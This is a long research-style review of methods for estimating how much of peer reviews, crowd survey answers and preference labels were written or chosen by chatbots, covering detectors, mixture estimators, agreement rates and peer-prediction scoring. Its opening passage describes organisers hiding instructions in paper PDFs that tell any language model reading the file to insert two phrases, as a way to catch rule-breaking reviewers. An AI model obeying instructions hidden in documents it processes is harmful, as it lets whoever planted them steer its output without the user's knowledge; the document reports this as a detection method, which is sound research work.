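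The organisers also ran a much stricter test, hiding instructions in the PDF of each paper under the ban that told any language model reading the file to include two phrases in its output. They chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, so that the chance of any false match among roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. Around 1.5% of those reviews contained both phrases. The same test flagged about 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action.

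*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 "reciprocal" reviewers who had broken the rules. Reciprocal reviewers have to review because they have submitted papers of their own. The test catches only people who upload the PDF and leave both phrases in the review, so 1.5% is a very reliable lower bound but a poor estimate of the total.

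The rules were also unclear to some reviewers. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Another 22.8% had used a model to expand notes into full text. The policy did not explicitly address this use, and Liang and colleagues' estimator counts the resulting text as model writing. Reviewers who admitted to doubtful uses often blamed their workload and lack of time, which gives some support to the idea that hurried reviewers explain the deadline effect.

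### What carries over to preference data

In both peer review and preference data, several people independently judge the same work, score it and explain the score in writing. But peer reviews are much longer. ICLR 2025 reviews averaged about 447 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Shen and Wang's data, roughly ten times the length of a typical HelpSteer3 justification. Reviews written before ChatGPT are also often available.

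Reviewers also have different incentives from paid raters. Reviewers are mostly unpaid researchers who judge work in their own field, and at ICML they could lose their own papers for cheating. Paid raters risk losing the job. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote about four reviews each in 2026, while HelpSteer3's raters made at least 19 comparisons each on average, so a rater who automates everything can affect more of the data. The share of preference labels that come from a chatbot may therefore not match the 20% found in reviews.

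Peer reviews provide useful evidence on whether people who use a model to write also use it to judge. A reviewer's score plays much the same role as a preference label, and ICLR publishes it alongside the review text. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement to AI. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because lenient reviewers might be more likely to use AI.

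Sharma and colleagues looked at this more closely, using reviews from 2024 and 2025. At ICLR, scores on a ten-point scale were higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human ones, by about 0.25 points for papers written without AI and 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The 0.38-point difference looked like favouritism towards machine writing, but it shrank to 0.10, which could be due to chance, when the team compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. The 15% threshold must also have misclassified some reviews, which would make real differences look smaller.

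The team then had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers without human involvement. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. For papers written without AI, its scores were 1.62 points higher than the human scores, but AI-assisted reviewers had scored such papers only 0.24 points higher than human reviewers of the same papers. If some AI-assisted reviewers had copied GPT-4o's score and the rest had given the score they would have given anyway, copied scores would make up 0.24/1.62, or about 15%, of the scores in AI-assisted reviews. This is a rough illustration, because reviewers used other models and prompts, and those who used AI may have been more lenient to begin with. But it suggests that text-based estimates could greatly overstate how many judgements came from a model.

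Metareviews showed a similar pattern. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, those with AI-assisted metareviews were somewhat more likely to be accepted than those with human ones. GPT-4o on its own accepted only 19% of a sample of papers, while the area chairs had accepted 47%, so the area chairs who used AI were evidently not just copying verdicts like GPT-4o's.

Models newer than GPT-4o may have better judgement. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Reviewers have more reason to copy scores from such models, and the copied scores may be harder to distinguish from careful human ones.

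The ICML trial avoids bias from which reviewers choose to use AI, but it can't determine how much AI use affects scores. The organisers moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the ban. This raised the share of reviews classed as human-written from 37.0% to 58.8%. The average score barely changed, at 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it on a six-point scale. If the policy affected scores only through the 22% of reviews that changed class, AI use could have raised the score in those reviews by up to about a quarter of a point, so an effect as large as the one Sharma and colleagues found is still possible. The trial also provides little evidence about reviewers who let AI make the whole judgement, because the permissive policy already prohibited that and the ban may not have stopped the people willing to do it.

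## Estimating model-written answers in surveys

Free-text survey answers resemble the written part of a feedback dataset more closely than peer reviews do. Paid online workers write both the answers and the feedback, usually in a sentence or two, so the methods that work on reviews have much less text to analyze.

### Short answers, new questions, different pools

In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two platforms where researchers hire respondents. On one open question, the median answer was 31 words when they suspected a chatbot had written it and 12 words otherwise. With answers this short, a survey of 500 people may yield only about 500 sentences. Ten independent marker words would then give a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for the 10,000 sentences in the earlier example.

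The difference in length can also bias the estimate, as it did when the astronomy papers got longer. A neutral word that makes up one word in 200 will appear in about 6% of 12-word answers and 14% of 31-word answers, so it looks like a marker word. This helps the estimate if the real model-written answers are as long as those in the machine reference. If respondents ask for short answers or trim long ones, α comes out too low.

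Differences in length also make the model's share of the answers differ from its share of the words. If a model writes a fifth of the answers, and its answers are typically 31 words long while people's are 12, it writes about 39% of the words. An auditor who pools all the words before estimating will get a figure nearer 39% than 20%.

Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026), in *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, prompted Google's Gemini to give short answers to three German survey questions and found no systematic difference in length from people's answers. They then trained a separate BERT classifier for each question. For questions about adoption and discrimination, one sign of Gemini was "is", a short spoken form of the German "ist", probably because Gemini wrote too casually when imitating an ordinary person. For a question inviting comments on the survey, the signs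 included the German words for "understandable" and "questions". Neither set of signs has much in common with words that suggest AI writing in peer reviews, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", so an auditor needs new reference text for every question.

The three classifiers caught between 97% and 100% of Gemini's answers. Their comparison answers came from a Facebook survey in early 2024, when respondents could already have used a chatbot, so the team labelled them "unclear" instead of human. If a share ε of a supposedly human reference is really model-written, and the machine reference is right, the estimator returns

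$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\alpha - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

With a true α of 20% and an ε of 5%, the estimate is 15.8%. Reviews written before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but a new survey question has no answers from that period.

False positive rates change with the question too. *Detecting AI-Generated Survey Responses* (Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, 2025) describes a detector built at the survey organisation NORC. It was 99% accurate on a general survey, but its accuracy ranged from the upper 80s to the mid 90s on questions in a medical survey. The human answers it wrongly flagged averaged 49 words, compared with 9 for those it classified correctly. A question that invites long answers could therefore have a larger share of its answers flagged even if nobody used a chatbot.

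The largest differences are between pools of respondents. With the same questions and entry requirements, Xu and Malkin suspected 4 of 50 respondents on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With so few respondents, the true Prolific rate could easily be 3% or 19%, but chance can't explain the gap between the two pools. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. If so, an interval calculated as if they were independent will be too narrow.

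### Seven surveys from before and after ChatGPT

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) compared open-ended answers from four surveys conducted in 2021 with those from three conducted between July 2023 and June 2024. Any 2021 answer that a detector flags is almost certainly a false alarm.

Their first approach was to ask a language model whether AI had written each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 6.2% of answers in the 2021 surveys and 30.6% in the later ones, with every survey weighted equally. Weighting every answer equally raises these figures to about 9.6% and 38.9%, because the largest survey in each group also had the highest flagged share.

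GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40% of the 2021 answers, so Zhang, Katoh and Pei preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fewer false alarms are a weak reason by themselves to prefer a detector, since one that never flagged anything would have none. Nobody knows what share of the model-written answers any of the four models detected.

Even so, the 2021 surveys allow a partial correction with the earlier formula for a detector's count. Setting the detection rate to 100% gives the smallest α compatible with a positive result. The table applies this to the published figures, using the average share each detector flagged in 2021 as its false positive rate.

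| Detector | Flagged, 2021 average | Flagged, later average | Minimum α, July 2023 | Minimum α, March 2024 | Minimum α, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 45% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 54% | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 18% | 14% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | −18% | 34% | 42% |

Averaged over the three later surveys, the four detectors' corrected estimates range from 20% to 32%, much closer together than the raw shares of 31% to 56%. But for the July 2023 survey alone, they range from −18% to 54%, with GPT-4's estimate below zero. A true share can't be negative, so GPT-4's false positive rate on that survey must have been lower than its 2021 average. This may be partly because the July 2023 answers were shorter, averaging 14 words compared with about 30 in 2021.

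The false-alarm rate also varied among the 2021 surveys. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1.2% of answers from app users recruited through Reddit and Craigslist, and 13.9% of answers to a Mechanical Turk survey about internet-connected devices. It flagged 24.8% of answers to the June 2024 survey, which was about cybercrime. For that survey, α is at least 24% using the first baseline and at least 13% using the second. The June 2024 respondents also came from Mechanical Turk, but they answered different questions, so neither baseline is clearly right.

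In the second approach, an analyst has language models answer the survey questions before looking at the collected answers. The models' answers are called "signatures". Zhang, Katoh and Pei generated 20 signatures per question, using four models at five randomness settings. They converted signatures and collected answers into embeddings and scored each collected answer by its similarity to the closest signature, with 1 as a perfect match. They left out one of the 2021 surveys because its answers came from an interactive task.

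At a threshold of 0.9, this method flagged 0.16% of the 2021 answers and 2.1% of the later ones, with almost no false alarms. The results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.8, the method flagged 1.6% and 5.5%, and at 0.7 it flagged more of the 2021 answers (11.0%) than of the later ones (9.7%). People answering the same question tend to make similar points even without a chatbot, which can cause false alarms.

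The two approaches therefore gave 30.6% and 2.1% for the same three surveys. Both estimates could fit the same α if the signature method, at its strictest, caught fewer than one in ten model-written answers. It would miss answers that came from an unusual prompt or that the respondent had edited. It also missed an obvious model-written reply, which began "I'd be glad to assist" and asked for the missing question. That reply had a similarity score of about −0.07 because no signature resembled it.

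Chatbot use very probably increased, since all four detectors and the stricter signature thresholds show an increase on average. The size of the increase is much less certain because the surveys differed in topic, platform and length as well as date. Repeating one of the 2021 surveys with new respondents would have given a cleaner comparison.

### Why the published figures are mostly counts

No study appears to have used a mixture model to estimate the share of survey answers that chatbots wrote. Most published figures, including both sets of results above, come from classify and count. Höhne and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to estimate prevalence as a possible next step.

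The estimate closest to a properly corrected one comes from a different task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts. They trained a detector on summaries people wrote before chatbots and summaries from OpenAI's models. The detector classified 33.3% of the workers' summaries as model-written. Correcting for its error rates raised the estimate to 35.4%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 43%.

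The correction made little difference because the errors nearly cancelled, and the team could make it only because they had old human answers to the same task. They chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so the 35% figure is a poor guide to opinion questions, even though Zhang, Katoh and Pei cite this line of research to support their own 30% figure.

Survey researchers used mixture models before ChatGPT to estimate how many respondents were simple bots clicking at random. Ilagan and Falk (2022), in *Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions*, convert each person's ratings into a few scores, such as how closely they follow the average person's pattern. They learn how these scores are distributed among known humans and among simulated bots, then hold both distributions fixed and find the share of bots that best fits the new survey. Roman, Brandt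 and Miller (2022), in *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys*, fit a related model.

Ilagan and Falk explain why the mixing share has to come from the new survey. A training set with equal numbers of human and model answers can't show how common model answers are among real respondents, because whoever built the set chose that proportion.

In simulations, their method stayed accurate as the share of bots varied, as long as the simulated bots behaved like the real ones. A chatbot's considered answers are harder to simulate than random clicking, so the same estimator would need a reference set of machine-written answers, like the one Liang and colleagues built for peer reviews.

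### An estimate from one simple question

Xu and Malkin's results are enough to try a small version of the calculation. They flagged respondents who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. This gave 46 suspected users and 153 others, but Xu and Malkin had no way of knowing who really used a chatbot. Two people who read the answers thought that 11 of the flagged respondents were genuine, and suspected 6 whom the rules had not flagged.

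One question asked for the shape of a red ball. Among the suspected users, 41.3% gave more than one word, often a full sentence, compared with 5.9% of the others. A long answer can therefore play the part of a marker word. If 13% of respondents in a new pool give more than one word, then

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{13\% - 5.9\%}{41.3\% - 5.9\%} = \frac{7.1}{35.4} \approx 20\%$$

Here α is the share of respondents who used a chatbot for that question. With 500 respondents, the standard error is about 4.2 points, so the 95% margin is about 8 points either way.

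That margin is calculated as if the two reference rates were exact, but they come from 19 people out of 46 and 9 out of 153. Allowing for chance in those samples as well widens the margin to about 14 points, so the estimate ranges from 6% to 34%. Recruiting more people from the new pool wouldn't help much, because even with an unlimited number the margin would be about 12 points.

The estimate of α, the share of answers written by models, depends most on how often people naturally answer in more than one word. In the baseline sample, 9 of 153 people did, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. For the same new pool, α is 26% if that rate is 3%, 7% if it is 11%, and zero if it is 13%.

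Misclassifying respondents also biases the estimate. If a fifth of the suspected chatbot users had written their own answers, and the other group was entirely human, a true α of 20% would be estimated as 25%. Chatbot users among the 153 respondents classed as human would lower the estimate.

A more serious weakness is that the two reference groups came mostly from different platforms. Going by the percentages for each version of the survey, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. Some of the gap between 41.3% and 5.9% may therefore be a difference between the platforms. If people on Mechanical Turk write longer answers even without chatbots, applying these rates to a new Mechanical Turk pool would overestimate chatbot use.

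A better question would be one that people almost never answer as a model does. Xu and Malkin also asked whom respondents would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing, but only 1 of the 153 others did. Doubling such a low human rate would change an estimate of 20% by only about 1.5 points. The gap may shrink in a new sample, though, because Xu and Malkin noticed the pattern in the same answers they used to measure it. The gap also depends on the chatbot. In their informal trials, ChatGPT often suggested Leonardo da Vinci, Gemini suggested Ada Lovelace and Grok suggested Elon Musk.

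A company buying feedback could mix questions like these into the rating tasks and measure both rates among its own raters. The result would apply only to those questions, since a rater might answer the easy ones personally and have a model write the long critiques.

### What respondents report

Researchers can instead ask people whether they used a model. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey by the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, in which 34% of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a language model to help answer open survey questions. This is close to the 30.6% from the seven-survey comparison, but it counts people who had ever done so rather than flagged answers.

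About a quarter of the respondents said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than 10% said they used it very often. If 25% of people used a chatbot for one answer in ten, and 9% used it for half their answers, 7% of all answers would be model-assisted. These frequencies are invented, but any plausible set gives a figure well below 34%.

The wording of the question also matters. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey, the most common reason people gave for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked German Prolific users in June 2026 and separated the kinds of help. Only 6% used AI to generate answers or choose options, about a fifth used it for minor language changes, and 73% didn't use it at all. The reported share of AI users could therefore be 6% or 27%, depending on whether the question counts language changes.

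People also under-report their AI use. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific respondents admitted using AI on the survey they had just taken, though the copying and pasting rules flagged five of them. In a second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 workers (35%) who had left clear traces of a chatbot admitted using one. If 35% of AI users generally admitted it and nobody confessed falsely, a self-reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of about 28%.

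Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, tried to avoid this problem with a list experiment, which hides individual answers much as randomized response does. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. Some people's lists include an extra statement about having used AI on a Prolific study. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom that statement is true. The estimate was 14.2%, compared with 11.3% among people asked directly, but this gap could be due to chance.

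To compare these answers with behaviour, the same team persuaded 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to share their chat histories and their records of completed studies. A language model classified the chats that took place during a study. By this measure, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but they did so in only 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions.

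The 68% figure for workers is probably less reliable than the 1.0% figure for submissions. The workers had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, and a single misclassified chat was enough to count someone as a user. Such errors could not have raised the figure for submissions above 1.76%, the share that overlapped with any ChatGPT message. But that limit covers only visible ChatGPT histories, and three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots at least monthly. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week may rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

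The share of model-written answers can average 1% across 127,000 studies and still be 35% on a tedious summarising task, and neither figure is a safe guess for feedback work.

Sehgal and colleagues also found that the top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. This makes the estimate much less precise than it would be if every submission were independent, in which case the 95% margin around 1.0% would be about 0.02 percentage points. The team instead resampled whole workers, which gives an interval of 0.72% to 1.32%, about thirteen times as wide. An auditor of feedback should likewise resample whole raters, since including or missing one heavy user can change the result for a whole batch.

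In 53% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range. These answers contain no prose, so none of these estimators can assess them.

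## Estimating model use from preference labels that contain no text

To check preference labels for model use, an auditor can have a chatbot judge the same pairs and measure how often the raters' labels match its choices. Raters who copy a chatbot's choices should match it more often than raters who decide for themselves.

### Matching the labels against a model's

Estimating α, here the share of labels that a model chose, takes three rates. The observed rate, c, is how often the dataset's labels match the auditor's model. The human rate, h, is how often people working without help match it, and the model rate, m, is how often copied labels match it. m is usually below 100%, because a rater may use a different chatbot, and even the same one can change its answer when someone asks again. A mixed dataset matches the auditor's model in αm + (1 − α)h of its labels, so

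$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{c - h}{m - h}$$

The formula is the same as for marker words, but it uses the rate of matches instead of the rate of a word. If c is 70%, h is 65% and m is 90%, then α is (70 − 65)/(90 − 65), or 20%. If h is really 68%, α is (70 − 68)/(90 − 68), or about 9%.

Auditing more labels doesn't help much with this problem. With 10,000 labels, chance variation in c gives the 20% estimate a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points. But the auditor also has to measure h, probably by paying people to rate under supervision. If h comes from 1,000 supervised labels, the estimate's standard error rises to about 5.2 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 30%.

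Many published comparisons of models and people are a poor source for h because they compare a model with the pooled verdict of several raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that such comparisons can make a model seem to match or beat human raters when the raters disagree among themselves. Suppose a model matches the majority choice 75% of the time and individual raters match it 80% of the time. If the model and a rater depart from the majority independently, they match each other only 65% of the time. An auditor who used 75% as h in the example would get an α of −33%.

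Cleaning the data first can cause the opposite error, so the auditor needs the raw labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, several of which remove or flip labels that conflict with the output of a language model or reward model. If a developer removes half of the labels that disagree with the auditor's model from an entirely human dataset, the match rate rises from 65% to 79%, and the formula gives an α of 55%.

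The formula also assumes that raters copy on typical comparisons. If they mostly ask a chatbot about close calls, its answers will vary more, so m may be only 10 points above h on those comparisons. Copying 20% of the labels would then raise the match rate by 2 points instead of 5, and the formula would estimate 8%.

### How far apart people and models are

The accuracy of the estimate of α depends heavily on the gap between m and h. If α is estimated at 20%, a one-point error in h shifts the estimate by about 3 points when the gap is 25 points, and by 16 points when the gap is 5. If m and h are equal, the match rate is the same whatever α is, so the auditor can't estimate α from agreement with the model, however many labels there are.

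Recent models still often disagree with individual people's preferences. On *DSArena* (2026), an online platform, users submit their own data-analysis tasks and choose between two models' reports. Three 2026 models judged 500 of these comparisons and matched the user's choice 66.2% to 67.2% of the time.

There is less evidence on how often models match each other. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models judge 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets. Two models agreed 74.0% of the time on average. On pairs held back for testing, the models matched the datasets' own labels 66.5% of the time, though some of those labels came from AI models or benchmarks. If m were 74.0% and h were 66.5%, the gap would be 7.5 points, and a one-point error in h would move an α of 20% by about 11 points. Leading chatbots may agree with each other more often, because the 21 models included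 some very small ones.

An auditor who knows which chatbot the raters used should get a larger gap, but even a single model can be inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Eight leading models matched the human labels, which could be ties, between 44% and 50% of the time. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the models' verdicts in 31% of cases on average, and in 24% for the most consistent model. A rater who pastes in the responses in the opposite order from the auditor may therefore get a different verdict. These pairs were unusually similar, so the problem should be smaller on ordinary ones. Still, lowering m from 90% to 75% in the opening example would raise α from 20% to 50%.

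Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. In *MindTailor* (2026), three models compared emotional-support replies. Pairs of models agreed 66% to 76% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 82% to 91% of the time on items that neither model called a tie. The auditor has to treat ties the same way in all three rates.

How often people agree with each other is a poor substitute for h. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had two people and two models compare research proposals. The people agreed with each other on 44% of judgements, and with the models on 64% to 65%. The sample was small (150 judgements on 10 topics), but a model can easily be closer to each of two people than they are to each other if their tastes differ from the model's in opposite directions.

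| Source | Comparison | Human–human | Human–model | Model–model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DSArena* | Data-analysis reports | Not given | 66–67% | Not given |
| Cao and colleagues | Response pairs from 17 datasets | 62%, on 23 selected cases | 66.5%, with some non-human labels | 74% |
| Ai and colleagues | Position of an advertisement, with ties | Not given | 44–50% | About 0.4 after correcting for chance |
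| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Research proposals, with ties | 44% | 64–65% | 82% |

People and models are closer on tasks with more definite answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model agreed with people on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels, and people agreed with each other on 88.9%. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three PhD students. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the students averaged 0.61 with each other. Every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students.

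*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests whether a model can replace a person in a group of annotators without significantly changing the group's behaviour. If it can, agreement among the raters won't reveal the substitution, but an auditor who has the model's labels may still detect it, provided m is higher than h.

Clearer rating guidelines make labels more consistent, but they could also make detection harder by bringing h closer to m. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, the students' agreement score rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed with the students more.

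Agreement with experts isn't a sign of human work either. The 165 online workers in the same study agreed with the students less than the models did, so workers who copied a model could have looked more reliable than those who didn't.

### Choosing comparisons that separate people from models

An auditor can make human and model labels easier to tell apart by adding comparisons on which people and models are known to differ. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three chatbots acting as judges preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

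Such pairs can be used in the same way as marker words. Suppose people choose the flattering answer 50% of the time and the chatbot chooses it 80% of the time. If raters choose it 56% of the time, then α is (56 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 20%. With 1,000 of these labels, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, not counting errors in the two reference rates.

The judges in that study were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an auditor would have to measure the rates again for current models. *DSArena* suggests that predictable differences remain. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and models did so 56.7% of the time. In 37 comparisons, the models agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The models chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, and users chose it in 40.5%. That difference is probably exaggerated,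 because the models also decided which report was more correct.

### Scoring raters against each other

Peer prediction scores people without an answer key, by how well their answers predict other people's answers to the same questions. Zhang and colleagues start from a version called correlated agreement. A rater gains credit for agreeing with another rater about the same comparison, and loses credit for agreeing with that rater's answer to a different one. Because of this penalty, a rater who always chooses the first response earns no credit.

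Correlated agreement fails when several raters use the same chatbot, because their copied labels also agree. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the auditor collect a model's labels, Z, and match up only comparisons to which the model gave the same label. A rater's expected score is

$$\sum_k \Pr(Z=k)\,\Bigl[\Pr(\text{agree, same comparison} \mid Z=k) - \Pr(\text{agree, different comparisons} \mid Z=k)\Bigr]$$

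With more than two possible labels, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same comparison more often than they would by chance.

This example uses only comparisons for which the model chose response A. Suppose honest raters also choose A in 70% of these, and two honest raters agree on the same comparison 70% of the time. Their answers to two different comparisons agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so each scores 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. A rater who copies the model always answers A, and an honest peer answers A 70% of the time whether the comparison is the same or different, so the copier scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

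The score therefore measures what two raters both noticed and the model's label doesn't capture. A rater who clicks at random also scores zero.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish "naive" cheating from blending. On each comparison, a naive cheater either reports an honest judgement or instead copies a chatbot or guesses. A blending rater forms a judgement and then combines it with the chatbot's answer.

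The method can catch naive cheating only if, after allowing for Z, two honest raters' labels have more in common than two chatbot users' labels do, and more than a chatbot user's labels do with an honest rater's. Catching blending requires much stricter conditions. Z must explain nearly all of the correlation between different chatbot users' labels, and between those labels and the correct answer. The paper constructs a case where the first of these two conditions fails and two raters who blend score higher than if they were honest.

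The team tested these conditions with labels from people and five models. The strict conditions generally failed because labels from two runs of the same model still shared information after the team controlled for a third run. The weaker condition generally held when Z came from the model that the simulated cheaters used.

The paper treats blending as complicated and impractical, which seems too optimistic for preference labels. An easy and natural way for a rater to use a chatbot is to ask it only when the two responses seem equally good. This is already blending, because the decision to copy depends on the rater's own judgement.

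### The test on preference data

The preference test used 10,461 comparisons. Two ordinary raters and two experts had scored each comparison on a five-point scale, and each rater had labelled about 180 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues treated all the raters as honest, then replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of raters copied GPT-4 on every comparison, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the dataset's most common label.

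The team measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Guessing gives 0.5. The new score averaged 0.85. The two best alternatives, ordinary correlated agreement and a count of how often a rater agreed with others against the model, averaged 0.70.

This advantage appeared only when the cheaters used GPT-4. For the other four models, an older method that estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together did as well or better:

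| Model the cheaters copied | New score, AUC | Older method, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The likely reason is that the weaker models were poor judges, so raters who copied them stood out as unreliable. GPT-4's labels had more in common with a human rater's than two experts' labels did with each other, so raters who copied it looked reliable until the auditor allowed for Z. Today's chatbots are probably more like GPT-4 in this respect, so the 0.85 is the most relevant result in the table.

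It is also the result with the weakest theoretical support. On the preference data, two runs of GPT-4 shared more information after conditioning on a third run (0.256 on the paper's measure) than two human raters did (0.225), which violates even the weaker condition. The method probably still worked because at most a fifth of the raters copied GPT-4, so it compared most copiers with honest people. On these figures, copiers would outscore honest raters once they reached somewhat less than half of the workforce.

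The auditor also has to condition on the right model. When Z came from a different model than the one the cheaters used, their labels often kept much more of their correlation with human labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each model that raters might have used and keeping the lowest result. This worked well when cheaters chose between two models and the auditor had labels from both, but it can't help with a model the auditor hasn't thought of. They argue that cheaters who all use different models are less of a concern because their labels are outliers, though this is less reassuring if current chatbots tend to agree with each other.

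All five models are now old, so these results don't show how well the score would detect a rater using a late-2026 chatbot. The paper also cautions that the method could reward the wrong correlations if models become much better than people at the task. It is less clear what being better would mean for questions of taste.

### Turning the scores into an estimate

The score ranks raters but doesn't estimate α. To estimate the share of raters who copy, an auditor would need the distribution of scores among honest raters and among copiers. Supervised raters could supply the honest scores, and the auditor could simulate copiers by replacing some raters' labels with new labels from a model. The auditor would then fit a mixture of the two distributions to the scores in the dataset. The weight on the copiers' distribution in the best fit would be the estimate of α by rater.

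Average scores could give α by label, but contamination also lowers honest raters' scores. In the earlier example, an honest rater scores 0.12 against an honest peer. If 20% of raters copy the model, an honest rater's average against all peers falls to 0.096, and the average over all raters, including copiers, is about 0.077. An auditor who took the 36% drop from 0.12 as the estimate of α would get nearly double the true value of 20%.

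Scoring everyone against a fixed panel of supervised raters avoids this. Honest raters would keep their score of 0.12, and the overall average would be 0.096, exactly 20% lower. The method also works if raters copy only some of their labels, as long as they don't choose which ones to copy by blending.

The drop would include random guessing as well as copying, but the match rate can help tell the two apart. Suppose a model chose 20% of the labels, raters guessed another 10%, and guesses match the model half the time. With h at 65% and m at 90%, the match rate is 68.5%, and the simple formula gives an α of only 14%. The average panel score would be 30% below the honest level, which shows that 30% of labels involved no judgement by the rater. The only split consistent with both figures is 20% copied and 10% guessed.

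This approach has not been tested on real contamination, and it needs several people to label the same comparisons. HelpSteer3 has such labels, but for a dataset with one rater per pair, a panel would have to relabel a sample. HelpSteer3's raters each made far fewer comparisons than the raters in the test, so their individual scores would be much noisier.

### Written reasons as a stand-in for labels

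When raters also explain their choices, an auditor can estimate the model-written share of the explanations with the word-based methods. That share may be very different from the share of labels. If a model wrote a share w of the explanations, then

$$\alpha_{\text{labels}} = w\,v + (1-w)\,u$$

where v is the share of model-written explanations whose label also came from a model, and u is the corresponding share for explanations that people wrote. Suppose w is 30%. If v is 15% and nobody copies a choice and explains it by hand, α for labels is 4.5%. If v is 100% and u is 20%, it is 44%.

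The earlier figures for copied scores in ICLR reviews (roughly 15%) and fixed-range answers on Prolific (53%) don't narrow this range much. Neither measures v for preference data, and a word-based audit provides no information about u.

An auditor could combine the two kinds of evidence by using the explanations to find raters who rely heavily on model-written text, then calculating the match rate for those raters' labels separately. With h at 65% and m at 90%, a match rate of 70% would suggest that they copied about 20% of their labels, even if a chatbot wrote nearly all of their explanations. The auditor would need to check that h is the same for this group, since people who want help with writing may also have different preferences.

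Zhang and colleagues point out that a human review polished by a model can resemble a generated one in language while making very different judgements. In an experiment with 500 ICLR papers, they had GPT-4 turn each review into 19 scores recording whether it praised, criticised or ignored aspects such as novelty and experiment design. They then removed what each reviewer's scores had in common with a model's review of the same paper, and compared what remained. This separated real reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the scores directly. A 30-word justification might mention only one or two such aspects, so there would be far fewer opinions to compare.

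Short reasons may also be similar whoever writes them. The models that Cao and colleagues tested agreed 88.2% of the time on which response had more of a given quality, such as detail or clarity, but only 74.0% of the time on which response was better. On 23 selected cases, seven human raters agreed 92.3% of the time on qualities and 62.1% of the time on the overall choice. If people and models also agree with each other about these qualities, a reason such as "B is more specific" could come from either, and the choice itself would be better evidence of who made it.

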